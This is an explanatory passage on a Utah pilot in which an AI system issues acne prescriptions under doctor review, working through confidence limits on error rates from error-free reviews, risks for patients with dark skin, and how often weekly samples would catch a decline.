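Regulators can also permit an AI system on the condition that people review its decisions. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.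 The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

Suppose doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of cases. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be below 5%.

| Cases reviewed, all without errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
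|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Irritation from acne treatments can leave lasting marks on dark skin. If 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, the error rate for them could be as high as 26%. After 500 patients, 50 of them with dark skin, it could still be as high as 5.8%.

These figures assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 100 cases rises from 3.0% to 3.7%. The figures also assume that later patients resemble the first ones and that the system stays the same. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after the 100th patient, the earlier reviews would provide much less assurance about the new version.

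The weekly sample has to detect any later decline. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong, a single week's sample has only an 18% chance of including an error, and it takes 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance. If the errors affect 1% of prescriptions for patients with dark skin, and those patients make up a tenth of the sample, it takes about 150 weeks to reach a 95% chance of including one of these errors. Choosing 10 of the 20 prescriptions from that group would cut this to 30 weeks, but doctors would then check fewer prescriptions for everyone else.
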